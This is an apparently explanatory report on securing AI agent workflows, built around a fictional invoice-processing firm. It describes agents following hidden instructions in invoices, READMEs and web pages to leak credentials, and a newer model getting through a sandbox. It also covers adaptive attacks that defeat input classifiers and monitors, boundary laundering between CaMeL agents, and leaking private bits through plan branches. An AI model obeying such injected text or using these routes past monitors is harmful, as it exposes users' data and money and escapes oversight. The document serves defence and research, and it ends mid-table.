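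Delaying an action gives someone time to stop it. The invoice firm can cancel a payment until the bank processes it the next morning, but this helps only if someone or something checks it before then. The firm could hold every payment to a new supplier until after the weekly reconciliation. It would lose no money to frauds that the reconciliation caught, but genuine suppliers might wait an extra week to be paid.

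Reversible operations limit the damage from a mistake. If the booking database keeps each booking's previous status, the developer can restore wrongly cancelled bookings in a few minutes. But the developer can't take back the cancellation emails, and refunds may be hard to recover. A workflow should therefore send emails and make payments only after checking the changes it can undo.

### Permissions that grow over time

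Even if the invoice firm sets the right permissions at launch, they may gradually expand, which the agencies call "scope creep". For example, the firm might let the email step write to any address for a week in December so that it can announce holiday closing dates. If nobody removes the permission in January, nothing breaks, so nobody has an obvious reason to notice.

An expiry date on every exception would solve that problem. The firm could also compare each account's permissions with the mandate every three months and list any permissions the step hasn't used. Removing unused permissions can break rare but legitimate tasks, such as preparing the annual accounts, so staff need a quick way to restore access. The agencies also recommend setting an expiry time on any authority one agent passes to another and preventing agents from changing their own privileges.

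An unchanged permission can become more dangerous as models become more capable. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI's earlier models likewise stopped at a sandbox that the newer one got through. The firm should therefore review a step's permissions whenever it replaces the model, even if the new model does the same job.

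## Instructions hidden in workflow inputs

The new permissions let the invoice firm's email step write only to addresses on file, but the step still reads whatever strangers send. If a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice, the model may follow it, using any access the step still has. The firm can make this less likely by choosing a model trained to resist such instructions, filtering the inputs or monitoring what the workflow does. These controls stop many simple attacks, but researchers have bypassed most of the controls they seriously tried to defeat.

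### One text with several authors

An agent's input combines a system prompt in which the developer describes the job, a request from the user, and emails, web pages and database records that the agent's tools retrieve. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, treats the first two as trusted and the tool results as untrusted. Developers put markers between the parts, but the model processes the markers as part of the same text. It has to infer from wording, position and format which parts have authority, and an outsider can imitate all three.

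David C objects to the comparison with SQL injection because it suggests that prompt injection has a complete fix too. A team that expects such a fix may install a product, consider the problem solved and give the model more access than it should have. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only make confusing a model less likely and less harmful.

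He therefore advises teams to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that a company can't solve indirect prompt injection once and then forget about it.

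### Where outsiders can get text in

Every source in the inventory that an outsider can write to, directly or through another step, is a possible entry point:

| Entry point | Who can write there | What the text can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Every step that reads the mailbox, with that step's permissions |
| Attachments | Any sender | The same steps, through text that a person opening the file may not see |
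| Support tickets | Any customer | The agent that sorts tickets, and any agent it passes them to |
| Web pages | The page's owner, and often anyone who can comment | The agent that opens the page, including private material it has already read |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier, or anyone who compromises the supplier | The agent's choice of actions whenever the tool is available |
| Code repositories | On public projects, anyone who can report a bug or propose a change | Build and review agents, and any passwords or keys within their reach |
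| Stored notes | The job that writes them, and anyone whose text that job reads | Later runs, which may serve other people |

The step that reads an outsider's text may have few permissions, but other steps read its output. In the invoice workflow, the extraction model can only add invoice records, which the matching agent then reads. An invoice's line descriptions are free text, so an instruction hidden in one can pass through extraction and reach the agent.

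### What an injection can change

An injection can change a step's goal. For example, the email step might send a price list instead of a question about a mismatch. The action is out of place, so a permission check or a monitor has a fair chance of catching it.

An injected instruction can also change a parameter, which is a value the model passes to a tool, without changing the model's goal. The extraction model still records the invoice but enters an amount supplied by the hidden text. Controls that check only the type of action miss this attack because the type hasn't changed.

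Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Two of the stronger ones, Progent and MELON, reduced attacks that switched the agent to a different action almost to zero. Neither was significantly better than having no defence when attacks changed only an action's parameters. Progent also blocked so much legitimate work that its score on tasks without an attack fell below 0.3 out of 1.

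The firm needs to check the values themselves. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, recommends confirming that sensitive values come from trusted sources before making a high-impact tool call. The payment code already does this for bank details, which it takes from the firm's own records and never from the invoice. Reconciliation with the purchase order provides a similar check on the amount.

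The hidden text may not contain an instruction. Wang and colleagues also tested attacks that supplied false facts to push the agent towards the wrong decision, and these often succeeded despite the defences. The supplier's invented fuel surcharge works the same way, and it contains no instruction for a filter to detect.

A hidden instruction can also persist into later runs. If the nightly notes job copies one into the supplier notes, deleting the original email won't remove it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) recommends verifying outside documents before an agent writes them to long-term memory, then checking the source and relevance of each memory when the agent retrieves it. The second check matters because a note that looked harmless when stored may be dangerous in a different task.

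### Build systems

Software teams use build systems such as GitHub Actions to test and publish code automatically. Some of these workflows now include an agent that reviews proposed changes or answers bug reports, which strangers can submit on a public project. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool to find out how many of these workflows an outsider could hijack. The tool looks for a path from an outsider's text to the agent, attacks a copy of the workflow that contains fake passwords, and revises the attack after each failure.

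The study covered 112,568 GitHub workflows and 9,154 public templates for n8n, another automation platform. The tool identified 4,174 of the workflows and 8 of the templates as hijackable. In the GitHub cases, hijacking usually made the agent leak passwords or keys.

The 4,174 workflows are 3.7 per cent of the GitHub collection. The share among workflows with an agent must be higher, because Fendley and colleagues collected workflows from active projects whether or not they used an agent. The findings involve 15 widely used components, including the official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI. A weakness in one component can affect many projects, so there are fewer than 4,174 separate flaws. A fix can protect many projects too, and several suppliers made fixes after Fendley and colleagues reported the problems.

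An outsider could hijack a workflow if their text reached the agent's prompt and the agent had access to sensitive credentials and a way to disclose them. Some of the vulnerable workflows labelled the outsider's text as untrusted and limited the commands the agent could run. Fendley and colleagues found that such partial restrictions often leave the agent another command with the same effect, or another way to send data out.

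They recommend letting only authorised users start the agent, or having a project maintainer approve outside text first. The agent should have only the passwords and keys it needs, and the workflow should restrict the agent's network access and what it can post publicly. An attacker can hide text from the maintainer or change it after the maintainer has looked at it, so the workflow should show the maintainer the full text and give the agent exactly the version the maintainer approved.

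The invoice firm's email step meets similar conditions. The list of approved addresses makes a leak harder, but a dishonest supplier may already be on it.

### Documentation files

Hostile instructions are even harder to filter out of a document the agent is supposed to follow. A README file explains how to install and use software, and developers ask agents to carry out the steps in it. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) added hostile instructions to 500 real README files and measured whether agents leaked private files while installing the software.

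A commercial agent that controls a computer, with access to a terminal, local files and the internet, leaked the data in up to 85 per cent of cases. The results were consistent across five programming languages and three positions in the file. An agent without internet access might follow the same instruction but be unable to send the data anywhere.

Kao and colleagues also tested 12 rule-based defences and 6 that used language models. Neither type detected the instructions reliably without too many false alarms, which isn't surprising because legitimate README files are full of commands. None of the 15 people in their user study spotted the hostile instructions either, but that is a small group. Even if one reader in ten could spot such an instruction, all 15 would miss it about a fifth of the time.

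Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 published defences they reviewed couldn't handle tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds, such as following a configuration file. These defences assume that every legitimate instruction comes from the user's request.

### Public web pages

Researchers can make injections work, but their experiments don't measure how often criminals try them. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. The company looked for typical injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of the suspicious text, and then had people check the results.

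Many of the injections Google found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests for AI agents to stay away. Some website owners gave AI assistants harmless guidance on summarising their pages. A small number of injections tried to steal data and others tried to delete files, but most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Malicious injections increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be from a very low base.

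The search began with known phrases, so it was better at finding crude attacks than skilled ones. It also excluded most social media and couldn't include private email. Someone trying to defraud the invoice firm would email it, so a low count on public websites is weak evidence that its mailbox is safe.

### Training and input filters

Developers can train a model to prioritise the system prompt and the user's request over any instructions in a document. The training examples contain injected instructions, and the model learns to carry on with its original task. Marking outside text clearly in the prompt takes less work. David C thinks this can make an attack harder, but he warns against relying on a list of banned phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

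An input classifier is a separate model that labels text as safe or suspicious before the main model receives it. A firm can add one easily without changing the main model. However, the classifier can miss hostile text that looks like an ordinary business message, or flag harmless text that looks hostile. In Google's search, most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

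Published tests often make these defences look better than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around a model's rules. The original tests of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but they used fixed sets of attacks or weak automated methods. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, keeping and revising what worked, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

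| Defence | Earlier result with fixed attacks | Result with adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text, or repeating the user's request after it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training the model to ignore injected instructions (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| Input classifiers (four products) | No single comparable figure | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Running the agent twice to expose injected actions (MELON) | Near zero | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

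The adapted attacks could use a lot of computing power. The automated attacks on the classifiers also received the classifier's confidence score after every attempt, which a supplier emailing the invoice firm wouldn't get. But Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people, with only limited information about the defences, beat every defence they faced. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either.

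These results come from models available in 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. The problem persists with newer models, though. The vulnerable GitHub projects that Fendley and colleagues list include one running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and another running Codex-5.3, both models released in 2026. The invoice firm should test its own model and filter together, using attacks adapted to that combination.

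Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful because they block some unsophisticated attacks. That may make a classifier worth running on a mailbox that receives thousands of messages, but it wouldn't justify giving the email step more permissions.

### Monitors that compare actions with the task

A monitor can also look at what the agent does after it has read the text. Task Shield, for example, checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goal. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls, because those calls must have come from the text. In tests by Wang and colleagues, tasks took about three times as long with Task Shield and nearly twice as long with MELON.

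In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 12,536 agent runs, with every step labelled, to train and test monitors. Some runs contain a successful injection, others an injection that the agent resisted, and others harmless content that looks suspicious. A simple detector using features such as suspicious keywords and outside addresses found 55.4 per cent of the successful attacks, but only 8.2 per cent of those in which the agent did one or two things for the attacker and then returned to its task.

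Pinjari and Saint-Germain then built a detector that reads the whole sequence of steps (*DriftNet*, 2026). It caught 763 of 775 attacks, including nearly all of the brief ones. It also identified the step where the injection entered in 98.7 per cent of the attacked runs, so an investigator knows which source to distrust and which later actions to check.

DriftNet raised false alarms on 8 of 525 ordinary runs, or 1.5 per cent. At that rate, the invoice firm's 10,000 monthly runs would produce about 150 false alarms. If five invoices a month contained a successful injection, DriftNet would probably catch all five, but only about one alert in 30 would be real.

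The firm shouldn't expect results that good. A single model generated all the runs, which have between 3 and 11 steps, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector. Names and companies in the data also partly reveal which runs contain a successful attack. The fictional company alone predicts this correctly about 87 per cent of the time. That wouldn't help DriftNet find the exact step, but it may improve its overall detection rate.

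DriftNet reads logs and can't block an action itself. It could still help with payments the bank hasn't processed yet, but not with emails that have already gone out.

Comparing actions with the current request also misses workflow identity hijacking, because the action fulfils the request even though the sender had no right to make that request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that compares actions with a lasting profile of the agent's purpose, so it can flag an action that goes beyond it. The invoice firm could base such a profile on its mandate.

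Once someone has found a suspicious action, a different kind of tool can help trace its cause. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a hostile web page while publishing software. The agent adds the attacker's access key to the user's account and later clears its memory. An auditor might notice only the cleared memory, but tracing the agent's decisions backwards reveals the key, which the auditor can revoke.

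Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on logs of successful attacks mixed with 1,800 normal requests, and it found where the injection entered in 94.17 per cent of cases. It needs logs of the user's request, the agent's reasoning, and every tool call and result, so the firm has to start keeping them before an incident. These logs will contain confidential supplier data and also need protection.

### Repeated attempts

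An attacker can keep trying. Suppose the firm's model follows one hidden instruction in ten, and the filter misses one in ten of those. Each attempt then has a 1 per cent chance of success. Over 100 independent attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
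| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Sending the same email 100 times doesn't make 100 independent attempts, because a model that has ignored it once will probably ignore it again. An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the figures in the table. In nine combinations of build component and model, Fendley and colleagues' tool needed between 2.3 and 6.0 attempts on average to get past all the protections. The tool could study the workflow and see the result of each attempt, while someone writing to the invoice mailbox sees only the replies.

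Failed tool calls can also reveal an attack. David C recommends watching for them, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. The firm could raise an alert whenever the email step tries to write to an address that isn't on file. One such attempt may be a mistake, but several prompted by the same supplier's invoices deserve investigation. Limiting how many messages each sender can submit would slow an attacker down, but wouldn't stop one with many email addresses.

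The firm should keep the likelihood of a successful injection at High in its threat model, even after adding a filter, because anyone can send messages to the mailbox at almost no cost.

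## Keeping untrusted content from steering actions

Several designs assume that a model will sometimes follow a hidden instruction. They put the limits in ordinary code outside the model, so the limits still hold when that happens. All of these designs have a drawback, usually that the system can no longer finish some tasks without help.

### The Rule of Two

The quickest to apply is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which names three properties an agent can have:

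- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have no more than two of these within a session, meaning a period in which the model keeps the same text in its context. If a task needs all three, the agent should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

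Meta's example resembles OWASP's, in which a hostile email tricks a mail assistant into forwarding private messages. The attack works only if the agent reads the hostile email, can open the private mail and can send messages. The developer can stop it at any of these points, by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, withholding private data, or requiring a person to check drafts to untrusted recipients before they are sent.

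The invoice firm can check each of its model steps this way, using the permissions it has already tightened:

| Step | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive data or systems | C: changes or sends something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Yes, invoice emails | No, if each session gets only one email | Yes, adds invoice records |
| Matching | Yes, suppliers' text inside the invoice records | Yes, purchase orders and supplier notes | Yes, match results that trigger payments |
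| Email | Yes, suppliers' replies | Yes, prices and supplier notes | Yes, sends email to addresses on file |
| Notes | Yes, the day's emails | Yes, match results for all suppliers | Yes, writes supplier notes |

Three of the four steps have all three properties. The email step is one of them because a dishonest supplier may be on its list of approved addresses.

An instruction hidden in an invoice can reach the matching agent through the invoice record, even in a new session, because a new session clears the model's context but not the database. If the analyst had treated invoice records as internal data, both steps would have passed despite this risk, since the matching agent would have only B and C and the extraction step has only A and C. Siu and colleagues similarly point out that actions that are each safe can together add up to a violation.

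Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For instance, it can browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. In such cases, Meta advises making sure that no attack can get all the way from A through B to C. This check suits a chain of steps better than counting properties does, but it requires the firm to know which of its data came from outsiders.

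### Fixing the plan before reading

In plan-then-execute, the model writes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted, and the software refuses any action not on the list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss at an address fixed by the user's request. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still rewrite the body of the email.

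Software can also check the whole plan against security rules before running any of it, as *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends. A fixed pipeline gets much of this protection without extra work because a programmer wrote its plan before any invoices arrived.

Another pattern limits what a model that reads untrusted content can pass on. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. A separate model with no tools reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Instructions in a hostile file can make this model wrongly answer yes, but the file's author could have got the same answer by sending a real invoice.

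### One model to plan and another to read

Most tasks need more than a yes or no from the documents. For these tasks, software developer Simon Willison proposed a two-model design in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software connects the two models and stores the quarantined model's answers in variables.

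Suppose the task is to find a customer's address in an email and write to it. The quarantined model finds the address, and the software stores it under a name such as $VAR$. The privileged model then has the software send a message to $VAR$ without seeing what $VAR$ contains, so hidden text in the email can't reach the model that has access to the tools.

It can still change the address. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, an injection into an agent with a fixed plan can't add a call, but it can make an answer wrong, which the plan will then use. In one of its examples, the quarantined model can read private notes and follows an injected instruction to copy them into a reply, which the plan then sends.

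### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a check on the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, which an interpreter runs. The interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. In the address example, a policy could refuse to send private notes to any address taken from an email.

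The program can contain branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder". Untrusted data can influence which branch runs, but it can't create a new one.

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, some of which have injections planted in the data. *LACUNA* (2026) reproduces the CaMeL team's results for two models. No attacks out of 949 succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one did with o4-mini. The share of user tasks completed varied far more, from 62.5 to 81.4 per cent across the four environments with o4-mini and from 1.4 to 53.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the environment where Gemini completed 1.4 per cent, o4-mini completed 74.3 per cent. A team therefore has to measure task completion with its own model, because the security figure is almost no help in predicting it.

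CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) tested it and found it significantly slower than simpler defences such as filters or changes to the prompt, because the model has to write a program where an ordinary agent would just name a tool.

Another drawback is that CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team whose policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL may run a long and expensive investigation before refusing the last step. Their extension, CaMeLoT, maps all the plan's possible paths and checks them against the rules before anything runs. When a plan fails this check, the privileged model receives the path that broke the rules and tries again. CaMeLoT can also check that a required step eventually happens, such as closing every ticket the team opens. It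 sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops.

### When protected agents talk to each other

The chain problem recurs when several CaMeL agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents: an orchestrator, a database reader and a notification sender. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A database record contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

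The first two agents correctly treated the record as data. The orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's instructions, so its privileged model read the hidden text and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

The test ran with CaMeL's policies switched off, but a policy that relied on tags probably wouldn't have helped, because the attacker's address was now part of a trusted request and would have carried a trusted tag. A list of approved addresses would have stopped the email.

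The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags when data moves from one agent to another. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The remaining 0.2 per cent matters because it is an average over a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who knew how the agents were connected would target that weakness. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested.

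### Information-flow control

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique that security researchers have studied since the 1970s. Each piece of data carries one label for integrity (how far to trust it) and another for confidentiality (who may read it). When a system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who could read both sources may read the result.

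Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and in another Marco asks about sales. A reply based on both can go only to people allowed to read both emails. That is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco}, which leaves only Alex, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco on its own.

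*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent built on this principle. A policy engine written in ordinary code checks the labels before every tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Another allows information to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Policies can also treat parts of a call differently, such as by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message.

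An ordinary agent with these policies soon gets stuck, because everything it does after reading one outside email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables, as in the two-model design, so the planning model's context stays trusted until the model reads a variable's contents.

Costa and colleagues prove that such a system can enforce explicit secrecy, which means it never passes secret data directly to someone who shouldn't have it. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can work out from the agent's behaviour. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which hidden text makes the quarantined model answer 1 exactly when some private notes contain a 1. The plan branches on the answer, so an attacker who sees which branch ran learns whether the notes contain a 1. Preventing this would, in effect, mean banning every publicly visible action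 after the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

In their tests of FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies. By their own count, none succeeded against FIDES with policies. The benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, which they reviewed by hand and dismissed. The kinds of result they dismissed include messages that the policy permitted, so their count of zero means that no attack broke the rules they had written.

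The labels were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A firm has no such list of attacks and has to work out which fields an outsider could write to.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
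|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Simple average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent, which is a comparison of the last two columns. Its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. Many of the lost banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, which the policies are meant to block. Others failed because GPT-4o mixed up its variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel completion rate from 41 to 68 per cent. Models have improved a good deal since, so the loss is probably smaller today.

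FIDES also takes longer because each question to the quarantined model requires an extra call. Costa and colleagues hadn't tried to make it efficient. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that many methods of this type slow an agent down substantially and calls for principled ways to relax a label when that is safe.

### From research into products

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, which other companies can use (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). GitHub's command-line assistant, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support for FIDES, but only for some tools. Microsoft reports no results from everyday use of either.

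Most of the engineering work is labelling. To connect existing tools through Microsoft's gateway, a developer has to define each tool's output format, write a function that carries labels from its inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy for it. The Agent Framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public by default. This makes the system easy to adopt, but forgetting to label a mailbox tool would let strangers' text through as trusted. Microsoft is asking developers whether the default should be stricter.

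Labels can be wrong in less obvious ways. GitHub's tools label files from private repositories as trusted, so a hostile instruction copied into a private repository would also be labelled trusted.

### One hostile invoice, step by step

The invoice firm doesn't need CaMeL or FIDES to use labels, because most of its workflow is a fixed pipeline. Suppose a fraudster, posing as one of its suppliers, sends a convincing invoice for 4,000 euros against order 3127. In white text on the white page, the fraudster has written that the supplier has changed banks and that the system must update the account details and pay the new account. Assume the worst case, in which the extraction model follows these instructions exactly.

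1. Ordinary code gives the model this one email. The model has no tools and can only fill in typed fields: supplier, invoice number, order number, amount and bank account. It enters the fraudster's account.
2. The code gives every field a provenance label, which records where the data came from and so what the workflow may use it for. Here the label reads "untrusted, from this email". The code writes the labels, so nothing in the email can change them.
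3. The code looks up order 3127, finds the supplier that the purchasing staff named on it, and takes the bank account from that supplier's record.
4. Before scheduling the payment, the policy engine checks where each value came from.

| Value in the payment | Source | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Supplier record, which only finance staff can edit | Must come from the supplier record | Passes |
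| Order number | Email | May come from the email if the order exists and is still open | Passes |
| Amount | Email | May come from the email if it agrees with the order and is within the 5,000-euro limit | Passes |

The real supplier gets the money, and the instruction has no effect. If a programming mistake had put the account from the invoice into the payment, the engine would have refused the call because that account was labelled "email". The code can also report that the two accounts differ, which is useful evidence of fraud. However, a supplier who really has changed banks must wait until someone in finance confirms the new account.

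The policy contains an easily missed exception to the propagation rule in FIDES, under which the result of a lookup inherits the labels of its inputs. Without the exception, the supplier record would count as untrusted because the order number came from an email, and the engine would block every payment. The firm has to state that the account is acceptable because only staff can edit the record, even though an outsider supplied the order number used to find it. An attacker can therefore influence which open order the firm pays, but not where the money for that order goes. Checking that the sender belongs to the supplier on the order limits that influence further.

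The label is also only as reliable as the staff who enter the data. If a clerk copies a new account number from a forged letter into the supplier record, the engine will treat the number as trusted.

Labels also help with the supplier notes. The notes come from emails, so they inherit the untrusted label and keep it for as long as they exist. When the invented fuel surcharge turns up a month later, the policy can block a higher payment based on it.

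### False data within the rules

Now suppose that freight charges vary, so the firm accepts amounts up to 2 per cent above the order. A dishonest supplier bills 4,080 euros for a 4,000-euro order. The invoice contains no instruction, and its label is correct. The firm's policy has to allow amounts from untrusted emails because honest amounts arrive the same way. Forty such invoices a month would cost the firm 3,200 euros.

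Nikolaou and colleagues describe a stricter policy that forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. The firm could comply by always paying the amount on the order, but it would then underpay every supplier with a genuine freight charge. Otherwise it needs an output check, because provenance labels show where a number came from but not whether it is right. One such check is reconciliation that also adds up each supplier's small differences over several months.

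### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Many useful tasks, however, can't be planned before the agent reads the untrusted material. An agent asked to complete today's tasks from a to-do list has to read the list to know what to do. Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks hide this problem, because most of their tasks give full instructions in the user's request. A defence can then score well by ignoring everything else. In their own tests, which include tasks that depend on what the agent finds, no defence combined strong security with high task completion and low delay.

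Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depend on the data in 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks, but in about 43 per cent of its Slack tasks and 44 per cent of its banking tasks.

One proposed design lets the planning model learn a little from untrusted text, in a form too small to hold an instruction. To decide whether an email asks for a meeting, the quarantined model reads it and answers only yes or no. The planning model uses that answer to choose the next action, and another call to the quarantined model extracts the date and names without showing them to the planning model. Hidden text in the email can still force a false yes, which gives the user an unwanted calendar entry.

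The invoice firm could use this for invoices that arrive without an order number. Code would list the supplier's open orders, and a model without tools would pick one or answer "none". A choice among eight orders carries three bits of information, too few to hold an instruction. But an agent that asks 200 yes-or-no questions about the same document receives 200 bits, enough for 25 characters of ordinary text, so the firm should also limit the number of questions.

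This doesn't work for a coding agent that has to follow an unfamiliar installation guide, because the untrusted guide is itself the plan. The developer can run the agent on a machine without passwords or private files, which removes property B, or approve its commands one at a time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and suggest building narrower agents. The objection seems right for that kind of work.

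It is much weaker for the invoice firm, which already knows nearly everything its workflow should be able to do. Even the email step, which had all three of Meta's properties, can become narrower. A model without tools reads the supplier's reply and classifies it as "accepts the correction", "disputes it" or "something else". Code then sends a standard letter to the address on file or passes the message to the accounts team. The letters will be stiffer than a model's, and staff will have more messages to answer, but a supplier's hidden text can no longer put another company's prices into an email.

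## How long-running pipelines drift

The controls so far look at one invoice or one action at a time. Drift builds up over many runs, each of which can pass its checks. It has several possible causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another, so an analyst should list them separately:

| What drifts | How it happens | Example in the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and records | A model edits the same text repeatedly, and each edit starts from the mistakes of the last | A supplier's payment terms change from 30 days to 60 during a nightly rewrite of the notes |
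| An agent's aim | The agent follows the pressure or the examples in its context more than its instructions | After approving hundreds of doubtful matches in one session, the matching agent approves nearly everything |
| Stored notes and summaries | Later runs rely on a note that is incomplete or wrong | A note that once read "do not pay until the dispute is settled" now only mentions a dispute |
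| The surroundings | Someone changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the inputs | A new model version fills in order numbers that the old one left blank |

Permissions can grow over time as well, but regular comparison with the mandate deals with those.

### Errors that build up in documents

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures what happens when a language model repeatedly edits the same document. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses edits that a second instruction can reverse. For instance, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference in content is an error, and nobody has to write a correct answer for every edit.

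The benchmark covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each test starts from a real document and adds related files that the task doesn't need. Laban and colleagues chained ten round trips, making 20 interactions. In each interaction, the model received the current documents and the next instruction, with no memory of earlier steps.

A separate program for each field scored the results by extracting a document's content and comparing it with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms makes no difference. Using a model as the judge was a poor substitute for these programs. When the edited document was about as long as the original, GPT-5.4's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

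All 19 models damaged the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a final score of 80.9 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 73.1 and GPT-5.4 with 71.5. The average was about 50 per cent. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 per cent after 20 interactions. Python code was the only field in which most models reached that score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 of the 52 fields.

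Individual documents' scores usually fall in sudden drops, even though the average falls smoothly. About 80 per cent of the total loss came from single round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points. GPT-5.4 had at least one such drop in 55 per cent of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38 per cent. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because the document still looks complete. If nobody has kept the earlier versions, a reviewer can't tell whether the damage came from one bad edit or a slow decline.

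### Why the loss slows down

After one round trip, GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 per cent. If every later round trip preserved the same share of what was left, the score after ten would be 0.943¹⁰, or about 56 per cent. The measured score was 71.5. The same calculation is too pessimistic for the other models too:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Compounded over ten round trips | Measured after 20 interactions |
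|---|---|---|---|
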